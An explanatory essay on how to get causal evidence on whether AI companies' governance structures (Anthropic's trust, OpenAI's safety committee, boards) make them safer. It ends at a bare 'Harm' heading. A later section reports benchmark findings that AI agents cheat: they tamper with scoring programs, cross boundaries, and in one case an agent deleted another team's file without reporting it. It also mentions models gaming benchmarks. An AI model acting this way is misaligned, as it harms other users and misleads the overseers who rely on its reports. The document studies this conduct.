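# How to get causal evidence on whether the governance of AI companies makes them safer

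## The claim that governance makes AI companies safer

Companies that build the most capable AI models legally resemble other companies. Shareholders own them, a board of directors appoints and supervises the chief executive, and managers make everyday decisions, including when to release a new model. A company's governance structure is the set of rules that determine who owns it, who appoints its directors and who can overrule its managers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both rewritten these rules, and both cite AI safety as a reason. The fear is that managers who answer only to investors will release dangerous models, such as ones that help someone make a biological weapon, whenever doing so is profitable.

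Whether a company's governance structure makes it safer also matters to people outside the company. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) consider how governments could reward companies with safer structures through lighter regulation, public contracts, or even a rule that only those companies may develop AI. Such policies make sense only if the structures discourage bad risks. McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought it was still unclear whether they do, and worried that an impressive structure might lead regulators to do too little.

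### Three forms of the claim

The claim usually comes in one of three forms, and the first concerns independent directors. "Independent" ordinarily means having no job at the company and no business ties to it. Anthropic wants independence from shareholders as well. In its 2023 announcement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it argued that corporate law pushes directors to put shareholders' returns first, and that directors who also answer to people with no financial stake would have "incentives to appropriately balance the public benefit with stockholder interests". McDonnell and Rozenshtein have some sympathy for the idea but warn that if outsiders can't remove or sue the people in charge, they can't correct them when they serve themselves, prove incompetent or misread the mission.

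A second form of the claim relies on a safety committee of the board. In October 2025, California's attorney general and OpenAI signed a memorandum that gives the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation authority to require changes to safety procedures and even to halt a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that the law require a board-level safety committee at every AI startup. The tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill is less sure that OpenAI's committee can resist commercial pressure. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

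Special ownership is the most ambitious version, since it changes who picks the directors. Anthropic's main device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. The company predicted in 2023 that the trust would lead to "better decision making when the stakes are highest". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it seems to be a body for good governance in general, without a particular focus on AI safety. The trust's membership gives the second objection some support. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four sitting trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.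 The founding trustees of 2023 included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### Who can stop a model release

Anthropic's rules are the most intricate of the five companies', and its stock-market listing in November 2026 obliged it to describe them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, creates five classes of share:

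- Class A is the share that the public can buy. It carries one vote, but all Class A shares together hold only 49.9% of the general shareholder vote.
- Class N has the same claim on profits and no general vote. Amazon and Google hold their stakes in this form.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it.
- Class T is also a single share without a claim on profits. The trust holds it and uses it to elect and remove most of the directors.
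- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, who can vote with it on a few limited matters.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, they decide those three seats and almost every other matter that comes to shareholders. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms.

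The trust needs all four of its seats for a four-to-three majority, and its control over one of them is conditional. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Zinner also notes an extra approval requirement for one seat. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. So Mowshowitz's first objection seems right as far as it goes, because a founder on the committee and a sympathetic workforce could deny the trust its fourth director.

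Both special shares can also disappear. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share has no expiry date, but 85% of ordinary shareholders can vote to end the trust, according to 凤凰网. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to do this a "kill switch" in June.

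The sources disagree about what power the trust has to stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The second account fits better with Anthropic's 2023 statement that the trust would receive notice of certain major actions and stay out of day-to-day decisions. The trust therefore seems to need the board to stop a release, since trustees can replace directors and a majority of directors can overrule the managers. The board also has a two-member safety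 and risk committee, made up of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such questions.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed the risks and recommended safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene in that decision, and Stokel-Walker notes that it may halt a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee does nothing, an approved release goes ahead. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's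 board, and Christiano attends the commercial board without a vote, which partly addresses Aprill's worry about overlapping directors.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no shareholders of its own. Its managers report to Alphabet's chief executive, who reports to Alphabet's board. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of the votes that elect that board. The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework leave the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils. These councils may be strict or lax, but their members work for the company whose product they review. No outside trust or foundation is known to have the power to halt a release.

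Meta's governance is simpler still, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The directors could object to a release, but Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined at the next board election.

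Elon Musk has the final say at xAI, which develops the Grok models. The company has been part of SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls, since February 2026. Fan and Nguyen group xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose founders cited safety when they chose an unusual structure. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, but it gave up that status in 2024. Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business.

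### What "makes safer" means

In 2023, Anthropic called its trust "an experiment" and "a considered hypothesis", and said it wanted to see how the arrangement works. That is hard to tell, because an experiment needs a comparison and there is no otherwise identical company without the trust.

The claim is about cause and effect, so it is a claim about two versions of the same company. Take Anthropic in 2026, and take one safety outcome, meaning a measured result that bears on harm, as opposed to a policy or a promise. Let it be the number of models that the company released before it had finished testing them for dangerous abilities. Call this number A₁ for Anthropic with its trust and A₀ for the same company in the same year without it. Statisticians call A₁ and A₀ potential outcomes. The effect of the trust is the difference between them:

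effect = A₁ − A₀

Anthropic had a trust in 2026, so someone could in principle count A₁ but would have to estimate A₀, because the situation without a trust never happened.

An obvious way to estimate it is to look at a rival without a trust. Anthropic is then the treated company, the one that underwent the change under study, and the rival is the control company. Write R₀ for the rival's number of hasty releases. The gap between the two companies splits into two parts:

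A₁ − R₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − R₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the trust. The second, called selection bias, is the difference that would have existed even without the trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic makes one hasty release, that it would have made two without the trust, and that the rival makes six. Anthropic then makes five fewer hasty releases than the rival, but only one of those five is due to the trust, and the other four reflect the sort of company Anthropic is.

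There is good reason to expect the second bracket to be large here. Anthropic's founders wrote a first version of the trust into their investment documents in 2021, two years before it was due to elect its first director. People who do that probably also hire cautious staff and set cautious release rules, and they would presumably have done so without the trust. The bias might also run the other way. If a company adopts strict oversight because it expects to build unusually dangerous models, its record may look worse than a rival's even though the oversight makes the company safer. Without more information, we cannot tell which of these tendencies is stronger, so the raw gap between two companies is weak evidence of the trust's effect.

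Comparing Anthropic with its own past avoids some of this, since the founders stay the same. But the trust gained its seats in steps, on a schedule tied to time and to fundraising milestones. Kingston, a business ethicist, quotes the company's April 2026 announcement that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. Kahn reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. The trust therefore grew stronger while the company grew richer and its models more capable, and any of these could explain a change in safety over those years. Managers also knew the schedule in advance and could adapt before each step.

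"Without its trust" is also ambiguous, because someone else would have to elect those four directors. Before the listing, that would presumably have been the ordinary shareholders, including investors. Since the listing, the founders have controlled every other seat through their share, so without the trust they would pick the whole board. If the founders care about safety as much as the trustees do, the trust may add very little safety today, even if it would add a lot when the alternative was a board chosen by impatient investors. Someone who claims that the trust makes Anthropic safer should say which alternative they are comparing it with.

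Researchers could get better evidence from a shock, an outside event that changes governance at some companies for reasons unrelated to their safety. For example, a court in Delaware, the state whose law governs Anthropic's trust, might strike down all trusts of this type because of a technical flaw in an unrelated case. Anthropic would then lose its trust for reasons unrelated to how cautious or reckless it had been. Researchers could compare the change in its hasty releases with the change at companies that the ruling did not affect. They would still have to assume that hasty releases would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and that the ruling affected safety only through the loss of the trust. If the ruling also scared off investors and led Anthropic to cut its testing budget, the comparison would wrongly attribute the effect of that cut to the loss of the trust.

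Most changes in governance are not like this. Kahn reports that one of the trust's five seats fell vacant in August 2026 because the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Whatever led the company to hire him and led him to accept might also affect how the company treats safety.

Another difficulty is that the companies being compared affect one another. According to Zinner, Google, which owns one of the natural control companies, held 13.4% of Anthropic's shares after the listing. The companies also compete, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution at one developer does nothing to reduce the largest risks if its competitors rush ahead. A trust could thus make Anthropic safer without making the world safer. It could even make rivals less safe, if they hurry to take customers that a cautious company keeps waiting. In a comparison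 between companies, the rivals' decline in safety would then look like a benefit of the trust.

### Legal power, use and effect

Arguments about AI governance often treat three questions as one: whether a structure has legal power, whether anyone uses that power, and whether using it changes safety outcomes. Evidence on one question is not evidence on the next.

Charters and contracts mostly settle what governance bodies are allowed to do. Anthropic's trust may elect four of seven directors, and OpenAI's committee may halt a release. But having these powers doesn't show whether the bodies will use them. One of the trust's four board seats came open in May 2026 and was still empty in late October, so the trust had chosen only half of the sitting directors during those months, despite its right to elect a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) concludes from the charter then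 in force that shareholders had chosen the other three directors and that the chief executive could break a tie.

Using a governance power does not guarantee an effect on safety either. OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. It is also unclear whether the board acted for safety reasons, since a later review, which Stokel-Walker cites, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman.

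A committee's power to halt a release can affect managers even if the committee never uses it, because it gives them a reason to finish their tests before they ask for approval. Trustees may also have influence without voting, because they advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions. A committee that has never vetoed anything may therefore be ineffective, or so effective that it never needed to. To find out which, researchers would need to know what managers planned before they thought about the committee and what they changed because of it. Companies do not have to publish such records. Aprill makes the same complaint about AI governance in general, arguing that the law requires so little disclosure that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is run.

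## What theory predicts about boards, owners and safety

A board of directors does not train or test models, so it can affect safety only by changing what managers do. It has four main ways to do that, and each leaves different records.

The most direct way for a board to affect safety is to veto a release, which its minutes would record. But a board can also influence managers without ever refusing a release, so the release dates managers first planned and the safeguards they added afterwards would show the board's influence better than a count of vetoes.

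A board can also choose and dismiss the chief executive. Departures are public and dated, although companies often give a face-saving reason for them (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*). To study safety, it would be useful to compare how often chief executives lose their jobs after harmful incidents under different boards.

Directors can demand information, for example by ordering an outside test of a model or by hearing from safety staff without managers in the room. These actions leave records in board papers and contracts with evaluators, which companies usually keep private. Finally, the board approves budgets and sets top executives' pay. Companies listed in the United States publish how they pay their top executives, so outsiders can check whether bonuses depend on safety. Outsiders generally can't see how much computing power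 goes to safety research.

Special ownership, such as Anthropic's trust, works one step further back, through the choice of the directors who hold these four powers.

Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, write the links as equations. With safety in the place of profit, the first two are:

board action = φ × governance structure + other causes

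safety outcome = β × board action + other causes

The effect of structure on safety is then φ × β, which can be small even when φ is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with a safety committee delays 30% of its risky releases, a company without one delays 10%, and a delay cuts the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 3%. The committee then lowers the incident rate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points, from 4.8% to 4.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in delays at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 60 risky releases from each kind of company. Detecting the difference in incidents would take about 43,000 from each. This is why Hermalin and Weisbach consider studies of what boards do much cleaner than studies of how companies perform.

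Their third equation runs backwards, from performance to the later make-up of the board.

### Boards that bargain with the chief executive

Chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board that supervises them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how such a board can still do its job. Their model has four steps:

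1. The chief executive runs the company for a while, and the directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability in the light of the results.
2. The directors either hire a replacement or bargain with the chief executive over pay and over who fills vacant board seats.
3. The directors decide whether to investigate the chief executive's ability further. This costs them effort, and the more independent they are, the more willing they are to do it.
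4. They keep or dismiss the chief executive on the basis of what they find. Expected profit depends on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

Chief executives who have done well are hard to replace, so they can ask for more pay and a less independent board in return for staying. They want a less independent board because further investigation can only put their jobs at risk. Adams and colleagues explain that directors give way more easily on independence than on pay because they regard their present degree of independence as about right, and a small step away from the best point does little harm. If the loss is the square of the step, a step of 0.1 causes a loss of only 0.01, whereas a pay rise of 0.1 causes a loss of the full 0.1. Boards therefore tend to become less independent after a chief executive does well and more independent after one does badly.

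The 2003 survey found strong evidence that independent directors tend to join after poor performance and that board independence declines the longer a chief executive stays. The size of the effect is less certain. *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020) estimated a model with similar elements and found that most of what the two sides bargain over goes into the chief executive's pay.

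If AI companies add independent directors after a safety failure, independent boards will be most common at the companies with the worst records. Comparing companies would then make independence look useless or harmful even if it helps. A separate problem is that a board may weaken just as its company's models become more capable, because a chief executive whose models sell well gains bargaining power. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 looks like an extreme case of this bargaining power. Staff and investors wanted him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave the board.

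The model fits some AI companies better than others. At Meta there is little to bargain over, because Zuckerberg controls the votes that elect the board. Anthropic's trust looks like an attempt to remove the choice of directors from the bargaining, though some bargaining remains because the nominating committee has a say over one seat.

### Boards that learn less

Boards both advise and supervise managers, and they need the same facts for both. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, journal version 2007) models the resulting conflict. In the model, the chief executive knows something about the company's options that the directors may not. Telling them improves their advice, but it also makes them more likely to overrule the chief executive, who values being in control. A more independent board finds it easier to intervene, so it intervenes more often.

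Suppose good advice is worth 2 to the chief executive and control is worth 20 (these numbers are also invented). A friendly board overrules the chief executive 5% of the time if it is uninformed and 12% of the time if it is informed. Informing it therefore means an expected loss of 7% of 20, or 1.4. That is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive shares the information. If the board is twice as independent, both chances double in the model, to 10% and 24%. The expected loss rises to 2.8, so the chief executive keeps quiet. The more independent board therefore overrules the chief executive less often than the friendly one (10% of the time rather than 12%), and does so with less information.

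In Adams and Ferreira's notation, slightly simplified, the chief executive shares information as long as the board's independence I is no higher than

I′ = (V₀ − V₁) / (V₁ × (b − V₁))

Here b is the value of control, V₀ measures how far the chief executive's choices miss their target without informed advice, and V₁ measures how far they miss with it. If b is below V₁, the chief executive always shares information with the board. A board that interferes anyway will choose better if it is informed, a benefit that the formula includes but the example leaves out. The more a chief executive values control, the lower the threshold. Owners who understand this may pick a board just friendly enough that the chief executive keeps sharing information with it.

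At an AI company, managers who fear that the board will halt a release might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities, or bring it the results late. Directors can't easily fix this by ordering full disclosure, because they often don't know what to ask for. Adams and Ferreira find that the conflict disappears when one body advises and another supervises, as in European countries with two-tier boards. OpenAI has a partial version of this, since the chair of its Safety and Security Committee sits only on the foundation's board. The model also implies that if managers report fewer incidents to the board after it becomes stricter, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the company has become safer or its managers are withholding more.

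### When every company has chosen its best structure

In both models, companies end up with different boards for good reasons. That alone can prevent a comparison of companies at a single date from showing the effect of governance.

Suppose each company has a share of independent directors that minimizes its incident rate, and the rate rises with the square of the distance from that share, so that being 20 percentage points away adds one percentage point. For three companies, the best shares are 30%, 50% and 70%. Each board is at its best share, and all three companies have an incident rate of 2%. A researcher comparing them would see no relation between board independence and incidents, even though moving any of these boards 20 points would raise that company's rate to 3%.

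The line can also slope the wrong way. Suppose one company has fairly harmless models, a best point of 30% and an incident rate of 1% at that point, while another has riskier models, a best point of 70% and a rate of 3%. Independence then appears to cause incidents. A regulator who believed this and cut the second company's share to 30% would expect a rate of 1% but get 7%. Adams and colleagues show the same pattern for board size and profit.

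Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, made this argument about owners. Among 511 large US companies, the five biggest shareholders together held between about 1% and 87% of the shares, and they found no significant relation between this concentration and profit. They had expected none, because owners who choose to spread their shares widely presumably gain something that makes up for looser control. But we would see the same result if ownership didn't matter, so the finding can't show which explanation is right.

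Statistical adjustment may not fix the comparison either. Coles, Lemmon and Meschke (2012), in *Structural Models and Endogeneity in Corporate Finance*, simulated companies that had all chosen their best size and their best level of share ownership for managers. The simulated data still showed company value rising with managers' ownership up to about 21%, then falling. Real data showed the same pattern, with a peak at 20%. None of the simulated companies would have gained by giving managers more shares, although the pattern suggests that most would. The usual adjustments, such as controlling for company size and industry or comparing each company with its own past, did not reliably remove the pattern.

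An important objection to applying all this to safety is that "best" in these models means best for the people who choose the structure. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders, just as a bank's owners can gain from risks that depositors or taxpayers bear. A company's board could therefore be ideal for its owners but poor for everyone else. In that case, companies with stricter boards might have better safety records even in a simple comparison. But I′ and the bargaining model would still apply, so the comparison would still be hard to interpret.

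### One company's caution and its rivals

The models so far have considered companies without rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

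Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

So the leader will choose a safety level no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the runner-up halves the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, even though nobody at the leading company has become less concerned about safety. The limit depends on the runner-up's enmity rather than the leader's, so a more public-spirited board at the leading company would not raise it.

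Having more teams can also reduce safety. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. If μ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.2. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) also shows that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

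The model makes the harsh assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that any added safety slows a company down. But it shows how a board with full authority and sincere directors could achieve little if a close rival is ready to overtake.

Statisticians speak of interference when the treatment of one subject affects the outcomes of another. Here it means an effect of one company's governance on the conduct or safety of its rivals. Suppose two companies each have half the market. Serious incidents occur in 2% of the first company's projects and 3% of its rival's, so the rate for the whole market is 2.5%. The first company then gets a stricter board, which cuts its rate to 1% but delays its products, and it loses 20 percentage points of market share to the rival. The new market rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 3% = 2.4%. The company's own rate has fallen by 1 percentage point, but the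 market rate has fallen by only 0.1 points. The market rate would have fallen to 2% if no customers had moved, and would have stayed at 2.5% if 25 points of market share had moved.

The rival may also change its behaviour:

| After the stricter board | Company's rate | Rival's rate | Market rate | Company's improvement relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers move, rival unchanged | 1% | 3% | 2.4% | 1.0 point |
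| Customers move, rival hurries | 1% | 3.2% | 2.54% | 1.2 points |
| Customers move, rival grows more careful | 1% | 2.5% | 2.05% | 0.5 points |

A researcher who used the rival as the control company would look at the last column. There, the stricter board would seem most effective in the one case where the market became more dangerous, and least effective in the case where the board did the most good.

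### Can caution spread?

The last row of the table describes a real possibility. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading company's capability is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can hold each other to a slower pace. At intermediate risk, racing and the slower pace are both possible equilibria. The model doesn't include boards, but at intermediate risk a company whose board could credibly halt development might persuade its rival to slow down too.

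Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their newest models from each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, however, knowing more about rivals' capabilities often increases the danger. The results seem to differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond, which is closer to an industry that releases new models every few months. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, a company that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it catches up. So if a rival speeds up after the leader pauses, that doesn't prove that caution can't spread.

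There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised that player's risk of a setback. In an analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often. This suggests that both caution and recklessness can spread. But the data supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance, and they found these patterns in a later search through the data. People playing a short game are also very different from companies with boards.

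In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. Executives give up little by supporting a slowdown until someone slows down.

### Predictions that evidence could test

- **Actions should change first.** If a governance structure works, it should affect delays, added safeguards and safety budgets before it has a visible effect on incidents. A fall in incidents without any such change probably has another cause.
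- **Boards should respond to results.** Companies should add independent directors after failures and lose them after successes. If they do, simple comparisons will tend to understate what independence achieves.
- **Stricter boards should hear less from managers** unless they have their own sources of information. Incidents that managers report to the board would then fall faster than incidents that outsiders count.
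- **Forced changes should matter even where comparisons show nothing.** If companies have chosen their structures well by their own lights, a law or court ruling that imposes a different one should change their conduct. If structure doesn't matter, it should change little.
- **The effect should depend on rivals.** In the race model, a stricter board achieves least when a competitor is close behind. If caution spreads instead, competitors should slow down too, especially where they can see each other's unreleased models.

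## How to measure the safety of an AI company

Researchers need a measure of safety to test any of these predictions, but every measure available today captures something narrower. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. For example, the number of complaints a hospital receives may depend as much on how easy it is to complain as on how good the care is. A valid safety score should agree with other measures of safety, predict later harm, and stay the same when only something irrelevant to safety changes.

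Measures of an AI company's safety fall into four groups: what the company promises, what it does, how its models behave, and what harm results. Promises are easy to find and compare but may have little to do with harm. People care about harm itself, but the worst kinds are rare, companies can hide the rest, and an incident is often hard to trace to a decision that a board could have changed.

### Promises

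Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will look for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored between 0% (no mention) and 100%, and vague phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm commitments. The criteria form four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

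Stelling and colleagues warn that these documents may not reflect practice, since a company can do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish such results. The researchers also gave credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a company can score well even if it sets its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it.

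This makes promises the easiest of the four measures for a company to improve without becoming safer. A company that copied the best provision any rival had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and its lawyers could do this without anyone running a new test. Promises are better evidence of safety where someone enforces them, and California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. But the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

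SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024 and updated them most recently in July 2026. The first round used all of a company's public documents, while the 2025 study used only frameworks, so a company's score could differ between the two without any change at the company.

### Practices

Practices are what a company does, such as finishing its tests for dangerous abilities before a release, or monitoring the AI agents that its own staff use. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which publish model cards when they release models, and some of which answer surveys. The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it sent 35 questions to nine companies and got answers from five. The institute could not verify what companies reported and had to assume that it was true.

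A company can look better on such measures by running more tests and trying less hard in each one. Testers have to work to draw out a model's abilities, so a half-hearted test may miss dangerous ones. The company can also pick outside evaluators who are unlikely to object, or commission a test after it has in effect decided to release the model.

Evaluators who work inside the company could make this harder. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports would give governance researchers several measurements before and after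 each change in a company's board or ownership.

Outside evaluations would not remove every bias. Access still depends on the company's consent, and a company may not invite back an evaluator whose reports are too harsh. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Evaluators will also find more problems at a company that lets them in than at one that keeps them out, so more open companies could appear less safe for a while.

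### How models behave

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to write. The security company Gray Swan launched a set of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its researchers write the tests, run them on newly released models and publish the results. They keep the test items private so the items don't end up in a model's training data.

One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat when they carry out ordinary tasks. Cheating here means, for instance, tampering with the program that scores the task or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan ran 20 models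 through 25 scenarios, repeated each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs with cheating over the scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
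| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models are the most instructive for a study of governance. Google developed Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash under the same governance structure, but their cheating rates differ by almost 55 percentage points. Something other than governance must explain the gap, such as how Google trained each model.

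A comparison between companies therefore depends heavily on which models the researcher picks. OpenAI leads Google by 7 points when GPT-6.2 Astra is compared with Gemini 4 Neon, and by 62 points when it is compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because twenty models from a handful of companies still provide only a handful of governance structures to compare. We would learn more about Google from ten more tests of Gemini models, but little about how boards affect safety.

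The same caution applies to changes over time. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, but this is weak evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust lowered it, because rates vary far more than this among Google's models, which were developed under a single governance structure.

Governance may still affect how models behave. A strict board might have refused to release a model that cheats in most of its runs, or insisted that the cheaper models get the same safety training as the expensive ones. If governance works this way, measuring only a company's flagship model would miss the effect. The right measure may instead be its worst widely used model, or an average across its models weighted by use. These measures can rank companies differently, so a researcher has to choose one before seeing the results.

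Some of the smaller gaps in the table may be noise, since Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking also depends on the hazard. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, two Gemini 4 models did best, followed by the Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (东方财富网, 2026).

The ranking of companies also depends on who tests them. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests. Three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8% to 9.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), another Chinese report. This reverses the order at the top of Gray Swan's ranking. Both results may be right, since the models and tasks were different, but a study's conclusion about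 which company's governance works would depend on which result it used.

Even the instructions given to a model affect how often it cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with and without warnings against cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a larger gap than most of those between companies. Tests can also fail to detect cheating. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

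A developer can improve its scores without making its models safer by training them on tasks that resemble the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. Private test items help, but a developer may still guess what kind of test to expect. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers.

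Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan, and an OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI. Still, a study of whether the committee makes OpenAI safer should not use Gray Swan's results as its only measure of safety.

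### Harm

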